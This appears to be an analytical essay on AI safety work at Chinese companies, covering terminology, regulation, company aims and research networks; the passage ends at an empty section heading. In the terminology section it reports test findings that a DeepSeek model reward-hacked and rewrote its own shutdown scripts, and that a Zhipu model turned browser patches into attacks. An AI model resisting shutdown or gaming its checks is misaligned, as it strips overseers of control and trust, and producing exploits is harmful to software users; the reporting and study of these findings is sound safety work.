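# AI safety and alignment in China's private sector, and why Chinese research networks are thinner than Western ones

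## AI safety, alignment and the Chinese companies

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The field developed mainly in the United States and Britain, where developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams and many small organisations do independent research. Chinese companies now release models that match American models released a few months earlier, but they publish much less about catastrophic risk, and few independent groups in China work on it.

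### Four terms, with examples

Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, reduced the cyber capabilities of its newest model in the autumn of 2026, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is a simple example of AI safety work, intended to limit the damage users could do with the model.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. It often fails in small ways. A model given a problem to solve may look up the answer or exploit a flaw in the software that marks its work, which researchers call reward hacking. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a set of tests that the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek commissioned from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, describes some tendency of this kind in DeepSeek's model. Cheating on a test does no harm in itself,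 but the worry is that the same behaviour would carry over to a system with real responsibilities.

Frontier risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation or loss of control. When a browser maker publishes a security fix, the fix shows where the hole was, and users stay exposed until they get the update. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 result in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had the update. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it, and that nobody can recall it.

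Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the phrase "emerging risks" in the *International AI Safety Report* and cover a slightly wider range, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to decide for themselves.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system. Developers and outside testers look for early signs of it. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's model rewrote the scripts that would have shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant cases. With guardrails (extra protections around the model), the share fell to 12 percent. The testers often found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, so the figures need caution. They also rated its ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods as limited, so the model probably could not yet do much with this worrying tendency.

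### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists distinguish safety from security. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and a secure system as one that withstands technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security.

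Officials use the word even more broadly. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that the word blurs the lines between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen sorted the risks of AI into six categories, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces might use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might set off unrest. American officials could share that fear of fakes, but few would classify it primarily as an "AI safety" concern.

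Suppose a Chinese company announces that it has doubled its AI *anquan* team. The new staff might work on content safety, which means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits, for example by stopping a chatbot from giving forbidden answers about China's political system. They might be security engineers who protect customer data and model weights from hackers. Or they might run tests like Concordia AI's, to see whether an agent resists being switched off. The announcement would be accurate in all three cases, and a reader of the Chinese text could not tell which kind of work was meant without more detail.

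Translation hides the ambiguity when the translator chooses either "safety" or "security". Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter, ChinAI, keeps both words. His *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "AI Safety/Security" throughout the title of the document it translates. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, switches between the two words in its list of a national standards committee's 2026 priorities, with "agent safety" a few lines from "AI data security".

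All this makes counting hard. Anyone who wants to know how much Chinese companies do about frontier risk would like to count teams, tests, papers or pledges, and a search for *anquan* brings in far too much:

- In July 2026, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), a state-led project to build a safety benchmark was addressing concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.
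- A Chinese standard for generative AI contains more than 30 safety risks by the count of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it. They run from biased algorithms and copyright to how a model should answer questions about Chinese history.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has compared safety tests at home and abroad. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it found that foreign tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

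Excluding every document that mentions content or data would also be a mistake, because these documents often cover frontier risk. CAICT lists loss of control as "medium-low priority", reasoning that the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, also includes loss of control.

Company pledges are hard to interpret for the same reason. In December 2024 a group of Chinese firms signed a domestic safety pledge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that regulators were already preparing standards based on a strongly political idea of safety, and that the signatories must have known it. The firms may have had more than censorship in mind, but the word "safety" in the English version of a pledge is weak evidence of what they meant. An accurate count of safety work requires checking which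 harm each item is meant to prevent, which is slow and often impossible from public material.

### The companies

The nine companies that matter most here are those the research firm SemiAnalysis covered in a review of Chinese model releases, which China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises. Some are platform companies, which are established internet companies whose income comes from services other than AI models. The others are AGI labs, which were founded mainly to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work people do.

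| Company | Group | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Platform company | WeChat and video games; the Hy models, formerly Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Platform company | China's best-known search engine; the Ernie models |
| Alibaba | Platform company | Online shopping and cloud computing; the Qwen models |
| ByteDance | Platform company | Short-video apps, including Douyin; the Doubao models and chatbot |
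| DeepSeek | AGI lab | The V and R series of language models |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | AGI lab | The GLM models |
| Moonshot | AGI lab | The Kimi models, strong at coding and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | AGI lab | Language, speech and video models |
| StepFun | AGI lab | Models that handle text, images and sound |

This list is not complete. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models in *Beyond DeepSeek*, including Huawei and the non-profit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They also describe a difference in resources between the two groups. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a family of models in many sizes, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less computing power and put most of their effort into a single flagship. A safety team at an AGI lab therefore competes for a smaller pool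 of machines and people, though it also has fewer models to test.

Most of these companies release at least some models with open weights. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

### The distance to the American frontier

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the Chinese model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day on which a public closed model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

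A lag like this grows by a day every day until the next release, so its length depends on when it is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but about 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service. At the October launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a different index from the same testing firm, which put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

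Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. Two to four months seems a fair summary of the lag.

The true gap may be larger than 93 days. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private, as Raschka says. The figure also describes Moonshot's best model rather than the Chinese industry as a whole. Concordia AI, for example, found DeepSeek V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas it tested. But the gap could also be smaller, because a comparison of open-weight models leaves out the more powerful version of Alibaba's latest flagship, which Alibaba keeps closed.

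For AI safety, the exact lag between American and Chinese models matters less than its rough size. If a capability worries an American developer, a Chinese developer may well have to decide what to do about it within a few months, quite possibly in a model with open weights.

### Two questions and four signs

Whether Chinese companies take up the concern with AI safety is a separate question from why the research network around them is thin. A research network consists of the people and groups working on a subject, together with the funding, jobs, meetings and co-authorships that connect them. A company can test its models seriously in a country with hardly any independent groups. It can also hire a safety team by deciding to, but nobody can create a research network that way. The two questions are easy to confuse because, from abroad, a company's silence looks much like an absence of outside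 researchers.

The contributor list of the *International AI Safety Report* illustrates how thin Chinese research networks are. Its writers come from at least half a dozen small Western groups devoted to AI policy and safety, such as Apollo Research, Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but from only one Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese company. The British government sponsors the report and a Canadian professor chairs it, so the list partly reflects whom the organisers already knew. Two senior advisers came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which suggests that the gap lies more in companies and independent groups than in eminent professors.

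Companies' uptake of AI safety is easier to observe, as long as one distinguishes four signs: what a company says, what it publishes, what it does before a release, and what it researches.

Public statements are the weakest evidence that a company is committed to AI safety. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in late 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation so that the whole world is safe. Tang clearly meant *anquan* in the sense of safety rather than security, which makes the remark more informative than most, but it does not commit Zhipu to anything. Signed pledges are also weak evidence until a company acts on them.

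Outsiders can check what a company publishes about safety. Tencent released its Hy4 model with an 81-page system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke describes it as the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Such documents are rare. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases and found published safety results for only 31. But the lack of a report is weak evidence that a company does no safety work. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly runs internal tests for frontier risks and doesn't publish the results. It would therefore fail on publication but might do well on conduct.

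The steps a company takes before a release are probably the most telling of the four, because they take time or reduce sales. Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Moonshot cut Kimi's cyber capabilities, although Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, still described a model that excels at software-security work. The skills for defending software and attacking it overlap, so it is hard to remove one alone. Companies can also have mixed motives. Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed limits misuse, but it also protects a product Alibaba can sell.

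A company's research shows whether it is trying to solve problems that no rule yet requires it to solve. An October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* featured DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking. This is alignment work, but a company that only wanted its agents to finish their tasks properly would do it too, since customers will not pay for a program that fakes its results. Much of the alignment research in Chinese companies serves both safety and commercial purposes, as does a good deal of it in American ones.

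## What Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were built to do, compared with OpenAI and DeepMind

One explanation for the gap between Chinese and Western companies is that their founders had different aims. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to build AGI and had already written about how badly it could go. They hired researchers who took the danger seriously, and those researchers formed safety teams. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were already running other businesses when they adopted AI. They used it to improve search, advertising, games and online shopping, and their staff worried about the harm these products can do, such as leaked data, unfair treatment and errors.

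This account fits the years before 2023 well but is much worse at explaining how companies differ now, mainly because it does not distinguish wanting to build AGI from being afraid of it.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman. According to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg, they meant to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg had long estimated a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2028, and took the forecast seriously enough to return to university for a doctorate on machine superintelligence.

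In a 2011 interview, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at 5 to 50 percent, but said nobody had a good estimate.

These beliefs affected whom DeepMind hired. Legg used to bring up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how candidates reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". By 2023 about 600 employees, a quarter of the staff, belonged to an internal AGI community he had started, and he led a technical AGI safety team. This is the best-supported step in the argument from purpose, because Legg himself described using his worry as a hiring filter.

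The evidence about governance is weaker. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, the deal reportedly required Google to create an ethics board (Popular Science, *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*). The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board. The only answer it got on the record came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened, was "progressing very well" and was internal. Outsiders cannot tell whether it ever changed a decision. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a separate research unit on ethics and society, which started from the premise that all uses of AI should stay "under meaningful human control" (DeepMind 2017).

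The safety team has lasted better than the board. In a 2024 discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member put the alignment and frontier safety teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. They had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. If the company's headcount was close to its 2023 level, these teams made up one or two percent of the staff, so safety was a small department even at a lab whose founders feared AGI. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe their team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, and say that it now focuses more on getting its methods into production.

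Hassabis still wants outside checks. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body to which developers would voluntarily give frontier models up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. An established lab could comply with such a rule more easily than a newcomer, but the dangers on the list are close to those Legg was discussing in 2011.

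### OpenAI

*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints two essays Altman wrote before he helped found OpenAI later that year. In them he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Altman argued that a machine could be dangerous without being evil. Almost any goal, pursued far enough, could make use of resources that people are using, and a system that did not care about people might remove them much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He added that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted, which he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He wanted governments to check periodically what the leading companies' systems could do. Beyond a certain point, he suggested, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, with a human approving each round of self-improvement, though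 he doubted that this would stop anything except accidents.

Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. So the future heads of two leading American labs were discussing loss of control with each other before either lab existed.

OpenAI's public launch was milder in tone. It introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and no need to make money for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits and, "if built or used incorrectly", enormous damage. In the copy of the statement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they hope to spread AI as widely "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely", and it is unclear when or why the company dropped it. Early on, OpenAI also described its work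 as finding the path to "safe artificial general intelligence".

OpenAI's fullest statement of purpose is its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

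The Charter also shows how fear of AGI can become a reason to build it. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, because advocating for safety alone would not be enough. Whether this argument is sound or merely self-serving, a company that justifies its existence this way needs a safety team for the justification to be credible.

Founding promises can lapse, however. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that they left out the promise to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This forecast obliges OpenAI to do very little. Altman also called the company's old nervousness about releasing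 GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry". Desmarais concluded that OpenAI now cares less about AGI, which seems too strong, since its mission is still to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

### AI ethics at the platform companies

Baidu went further than the other Chinese giants in joining Western discussions. On 16 October 2018 the Partnership on AI (2018), an American-led consortium of companies, non-profits and research groups, announced Baidu as its first Chinese member. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be "an afterthought".

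The announcement's example of limiting AI's unintended consequences was the driverless car. Baidu had made "safety and security" its first principle for autonomous driving, and in July 2018 it had published a safety report on its Apollo driving platform. This was serious work, because a car that brakes late can kill someone, but the danger it addressed was a machine doing a narrow job badly. None of the Partnership on AI's three working groups at the time was about AGI. They covered labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability.

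Zhang left Baidu in 2019 for Tsinghua University. In 2023 he signed the public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His career is only one example, but it fits the idea that this concern was easier to pursue at a university than at a search company.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in June 2020, after less than two years as a member. It cited the membership fee and its finances, while outside experts pointed to tension between the United States and China, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. IndiaAI, an Indian government site, quoted Baidu as saying it shared the partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal.

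The public evidence does not settle whether Baidu left the partnership over money or politics. The membership fee is small for a company of Baidu's size, so if money was the reason, the partnership cannot have mattered much to the business, as we would expect from the argument from purpose. If the reason was politics, the departure has little to do with purpose.

Tencent worked out its position mostly through Tencent Research Institute, its in-house policy think tank. In September 2018 its founder, Pony Ma, said that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, and the institute developed these four words into an ethics framework. The first three are qualities of a good consumer product, although "controllable" could cover many things, including loss of control.

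By early 2024 the institute was also writing about alignment, in a report on the security and ethics of large models. The concrete dangers it listed were still fairly conventional. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* mentions that the Tencent report highlighted a well-known list of ten critical software vulnerabilities in language models, which CAICT later cited too. So people at Tencent were reading the international literature. The institute's publications don't show whether the people who trained Tencent's models were reading its reports.

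Alibaba set up a committee on technology ethics in September 2022, with principles that included privacy, security and human control. In 2023, Alibaba researchers asked specialists in fields such as sociology, psychology and law to write questions designed to draw prejudiced or harmful replies from a chatbot, and then to write better replies. The researchers released the collection for others to use under the name "100PoisonMpts". This was alignment work that dealt with fairness and tact.

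Western platform companies had much the same agenda as Chinese ones in these years. Amazon, Apple and Facebook also belonged to the Partnership on AI, which usually dealt with digital privacy and algorithmic bias. Around 2018 the main divide was between OpenAI and DeepMind on one side and nearly everyone else, in China or outside it, on the other. This is the best argument that what companies were built to do explains how much attention they gave AGI risk, and it counts against the idea that Chinese companies neglected that risk because of something peculiarly Chinese.

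Political caution is another possible explanation for why big Chinese companies said little about AGI after 2020. In October of that year Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and the authorities stopped the enormous share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The technology writer Afra argues in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that big Chinese companies then stopped describing grand visions of the future and talked about compliance and stability. Many founders were afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. A chief executive might therefore have avoided speculating about superintelligence whatever he privately believed, so silence between 2020 and 2025 is poor evidence of what these companies were built to do. But the crackdown cannot explain why the ethics principles of 2018, written before it, mostly left out AGI.

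### AGI as a Chinese ambition

Since 2023 the aims of Chinese and Western companies have moved closer together. Several younger Chinese companies now say openly that they want to build AGI. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, MiniMax started in 2021, and DeepSeek and Moonshot followed in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money running a hedge fund, and in his few interviews he has called AGI the goal. He has talked about curiosity and about China's duty to contribute original research. Unlike Legg and the Altman of 2015, who also wanted to build AGI, he has said hardly anything about its dangers.

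The platform companies have changed as well. On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in Hangzhou about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he described as intelligence that surpasses humans and improves itself. According to Afra, this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached ASI. She thinks Chinese technologists are usually practical and use the word AGI constantly without believing in it.

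Wu described three stages, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives in a full English transcript. In the first, models learn from the written record of human knowledge. In the second, which he said was already under way, they act in the world by using software tools and writing code. In the third they surpass humans. Wu gave two conditions for this last stage:

- AI needs raw data straight from the physical world, because at present it mostly gets people's summaries. A carmaker plans next year's model from customer surveys, he said, whereas an AI with all the data from the vehicles themselves could design a far better car.
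- AI has to learn by itself. Models would build their own training systems, improve their own architecture and adjust their parameters after every interaction, until an early form of ASI emerged.

Wu said that after this point humanity would have pressed the "accelerator". He did not mention loss of control, misuse or safety testing. He mentioned privacy once, as a reason for running models on people's own devices. He said that humans would define the goals in the second stage, but in his account of the third stage nobody sets any. He asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He then described programmers who give an instruction in the evening and find a finished system in the morning.

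Ten years earlier, Altman had warned that software that improves itself might make things "get out of control very quickly", and argued that a human should have to approve each step at that point. Wu treated the same process as a milestone. The technical forecasts in the two texts are nearly identical, which shows that people can believe in superintelligence without fearing it.

The setting partly explains the omission. Wu was promoting Alibaba's business at a cloud computing conference. He predicted that only five or six giant AI clouds would survive worldwide, placed Alibaba among the leaders, and confirmed a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on infrastructure over three years. In a note above Afra's essay, the editor wrote that Alibaba's shares had jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans. The editor thought Wu seemed sincere, but suggested that the jump explains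 the new talk of ASI better than conviction does. In November Wu described a similar path to ASI at a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen, again emphasizing the computing power it would take, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost.

But a sales pitch can include a warning. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, published a memo promising everyone a personal superintelligence. He too was justifying vast spending to investors, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced. Those two sentences of caution were easy to write and may have changed nothing at Meta, but they suggest that an American executive expects his audience to ask about risk, while Wu apparently did not.

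### How well the explanation holds

SemiAnalysis found that Chinese start-ups publish safety results more often than the giants, but this is weak evidence that AGI labs do more safety work than platform companies because of their purpose. The comparison counts by release, which puts a company like Alibaba at a disadvantage. Wu said Alibaba had opened more than 300 models of all sizes, and nobody expects a separate safety report for each. A lab that releases a few large models a year will score better for the same effort.

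DeepSeek is a bigger problem for the explanation. Few companies have focused so closely on AGI or had so few other products, yet for most of its history DeepSeek published almost nothing about frontier risk. Its reported internal tests may mean that it takes the risks seriously but dislikes talking about them. Even so, OpenAI and DeepMind thought that making AGI safe included persuading other people to worry about it, and DeepSeek has shown little interest in doing that.

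Tencent's Hy4 system card, by contrast, includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, even though the company's reliance on games and WeChat should make it one of the last to test for catastrophic misuse.

The Western platform companies don't fit much better. Google, like Baidu, grew rich on search advertising, and it has one of the strongest AGI safety teams in the world because it bought DeepMind, whose founders cared about AGI safety. Meta has no such history, and for years its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Meta nevertheless published a safety framework in February 2025 that set levels of cyber, chemical and biological risk at which it would hold back a model or stop developing it. It and most of its rivals had promised to publish such frameworks the year before, at an international summit in Seoul. A published framework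 is only modest evidence of what a company will do under pressure, but Meta's shows that a promise made alongside competitors can lead a company to publish one even if concern about AGI played no part in its founding.

The aim of building AGI seems to matter less than whether influential people inside a company feared AGI when they were choosing their first colleagues. DeepMind and OpenAI had such people. The Chinese platform companies did not, as far as outsiders can tell. Most of the newer Chinese labs adopted the goal of building AGI without sharing that fear.

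If this is right, new staff can also bring a concern for safety to a company after its founding. In 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. OpenAI routinely published system cards with its major models, and his experience there may have influenced Tencent's decision to publish one for Hy4. A wish to win foreign customers would explain that decision just as well.

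## How Chinese regulation sets the work of company safety teams

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first meet the requirements of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Lee describes the CAC as a Communist Party organ that oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. Its requirements give company safety teams many compulsory tasks, nearly all about content safety. These tasks could crowd out work on frontier risk, or they could help companies build the staff and habits needed for it.

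### One chatbot, from training to launch

A Chinese company that plans to train a language model for a chatbot faces its first compulsory check, an ethics review, before training begins. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises the final measures on this review, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this condition. A company can use an outside service centre for the review, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts.

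Ethics review is the compulsory step that could most easily address frontier risk, because a committee can ask what a model might be able to do before the company builds it. It is unclear whether committees will ask this. When the measures came out, state institutes were still planning standards for assessing risks and for the skills reviewers need. A committee of the company's own employees may also be reluctant to stop a flagship project.

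Next the company checks its training data against the standard CSET translated, which comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published it as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. Staff must also inspect at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 98 percent of them must be acceptable. This step mostly covers content safety, with some attention to copyright and privacy.

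Then the model has to answer questions. The company prepares three sets:

- At least 2,000 questions cover 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw 1,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample.

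The third set means a chatbot can't pass by refusing every sensitive topic. A chatbot that won't discuss Chinese history at all fails, as does one that gives a forbidden account of it.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The first group includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. It could cover a question about making a bomb, so the test probably catches some dangerous misuse. But none of the 31 headings is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The test also relies on questions and answers, which give little evidence of what an agent does once it has tools and a goal.

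Finally, the company files the chatbot with the CAC's provincial office, handing over its own assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials test the model themselves before the CAC approves it. If the chatbot fails, the company must fix it and reapply before offering it to the public. The delay is probably the worst part for a start-up. Leading models are only months apart, so a chatbot that waits three months for approval may be out of date when it appears.

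The filing rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that uses a powerful model only in-house does not have to file it. This exemption matters because loss of control could begin inside a developer long before any customer sees the model.

### After the launch

The company's duties continue after the chatbot launches. It must label the chatbot's output with visible marks and with hidden ones that help trace a file. Under guidance the Supreme People's Court published on 7 September 2026, the company is also liable if someone complains that the chatbot's output damages their reputation or privacy and the company does not act promptly. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng describes both duties in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), an essay on cybersecurity law.

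Zou also gives the maximum fines under the revised Cybersecurity Law: 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. These are general penalties for security failures with especially serious consequences, not for failing the filing test. A company as large as ByteDance could easily pay the larger fine, but regulators can also order it to suspend its chatbot, which would hurt it much more.

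Further rules have applied to chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction since 15 July 2026. According to Concordia AI, providers must intervene when a user seems suicidal and may not offer virtual partners to minors. Meeting these rules is AI safety work because it can save lives, but it is unrelated to frontier risk.

There is no comparable routine for frontier risk. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang said the rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

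### Whether compliance uses up the safety effort

Lee argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate constraint is usually the fear of breaking a rule, especially on politically sensitive content, because a violation can jeopardise its future business. Developers find it hard to prioritise a distant catastrophe when their political and commercial survival is already at stake.

Regulation gives safety teams an incentive to put the required tests first. If a safety manager has ten engineers and the chatbot has to pass its filing test next month, the engineers will work on the filing test. A test of whether the chatbot helps users make biological weapons has no deadline or official pass mark, and nobody outside the company will notice if it is delayed until next year.

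State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay gives companies little reason to change these priorities. After political security, he turns to five other risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a long extract on a Chinese financial site, gives in order:

- AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage, in which some countries and organisations can find software flaws in bulk and threaten China's critical infrastructure.
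- Secrets leak more easily, partly because foreign spies use AI to collect them and partly because Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- Countries with a technological lead use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
- AI strains the government of society through biased algorithms, misused personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions.
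- AI changes warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen's concerns go beyond censorship. He ranks cyberattacks, a frontier risk, second, but presents them as a danger to China from others. Loss of control is not among his six headings. His remedies, as Lee lists them, are stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more home-grown technology. A company that took its priorities from the essay would guard its data and block political rumours, but it would find little reason there to test whether its own agent resists being switched off.

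The argument that compliance absorbs the safety effort still has two weaknesses. Lee gives no figures for staff or budgets, so her essay doesn't show how much of the effort goes to content. The argument also assumes that a company has a fixed amount of effort to spend on safety. If a start-up hires twenty people only to comply with the law, their work on content doesn't displace other safety work. The assumption is more plausible for things a company can't quickly get more of, such as its chief executive's attention or its best researchers' time.

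### ByteDance's data and safety department

In August 2026 the Chinese press reported that ByteDance, one of China's largest AI companies, had created a top-level department called AI Data and *Anquan*. It ranks alongside the video app Douyin and Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's models. In October Concordia AI listed it as ByteDance's "new safety department". If that description is right, ByteDance has put safety on the same level as its most important products.

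36Kr's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」*, the fullest account of ByteDance's new AI department, suggests that the department works mainly on data rather than safety. The headline mentions data but not safety. The department's core job is to supply training data for all of ByteDance's models. It sets standards, finds and buys data, generates and cleans it, and checks its quality. ByteDance formed the department by merging several data teams. One of them, with about a hundred people, had a safety compliance function as well as product managers, data engineers, buyers and quality inspectors. 36Kr does not otherwise mention safety work.

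Other reports also focus on the department's data work. TechNode lists only data tasks. Zimubang's commentary *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026) compares the department to a manufacturer's supply chain and covers copyright, privacy and safety in one sentence. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, has some relevant experience. Yang Liang reports in *消息称字节AI数据与安全负责人傅越将离职* (2026) that he ran TikTok's platform responsibility team, which TikTok formed by merging its core product team with its trust and safety product team. But trust and safety at a video app mostly means moderating what users post.

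On this evidence, safety is a small part of the department's work and probably consists mostly of making sure ByteDance may legally use its data. But the evidence is thin, because 36Kr relied on unnamed sources and ByteDance had not replied to its questions. Frontier work may also happen elsewhere in the company. Concordia AI lists a March 2026 paper from ByteDance and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory on testing the safety of language models in scientific fields.

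The case fits the commercial half of Lee's argument better than the political half. ByteDance had decided against distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, so it needed far more data of its own. The department does most of its work to meet that need and very little because of censorship.

### Whether companies can add frontier risk to the routine

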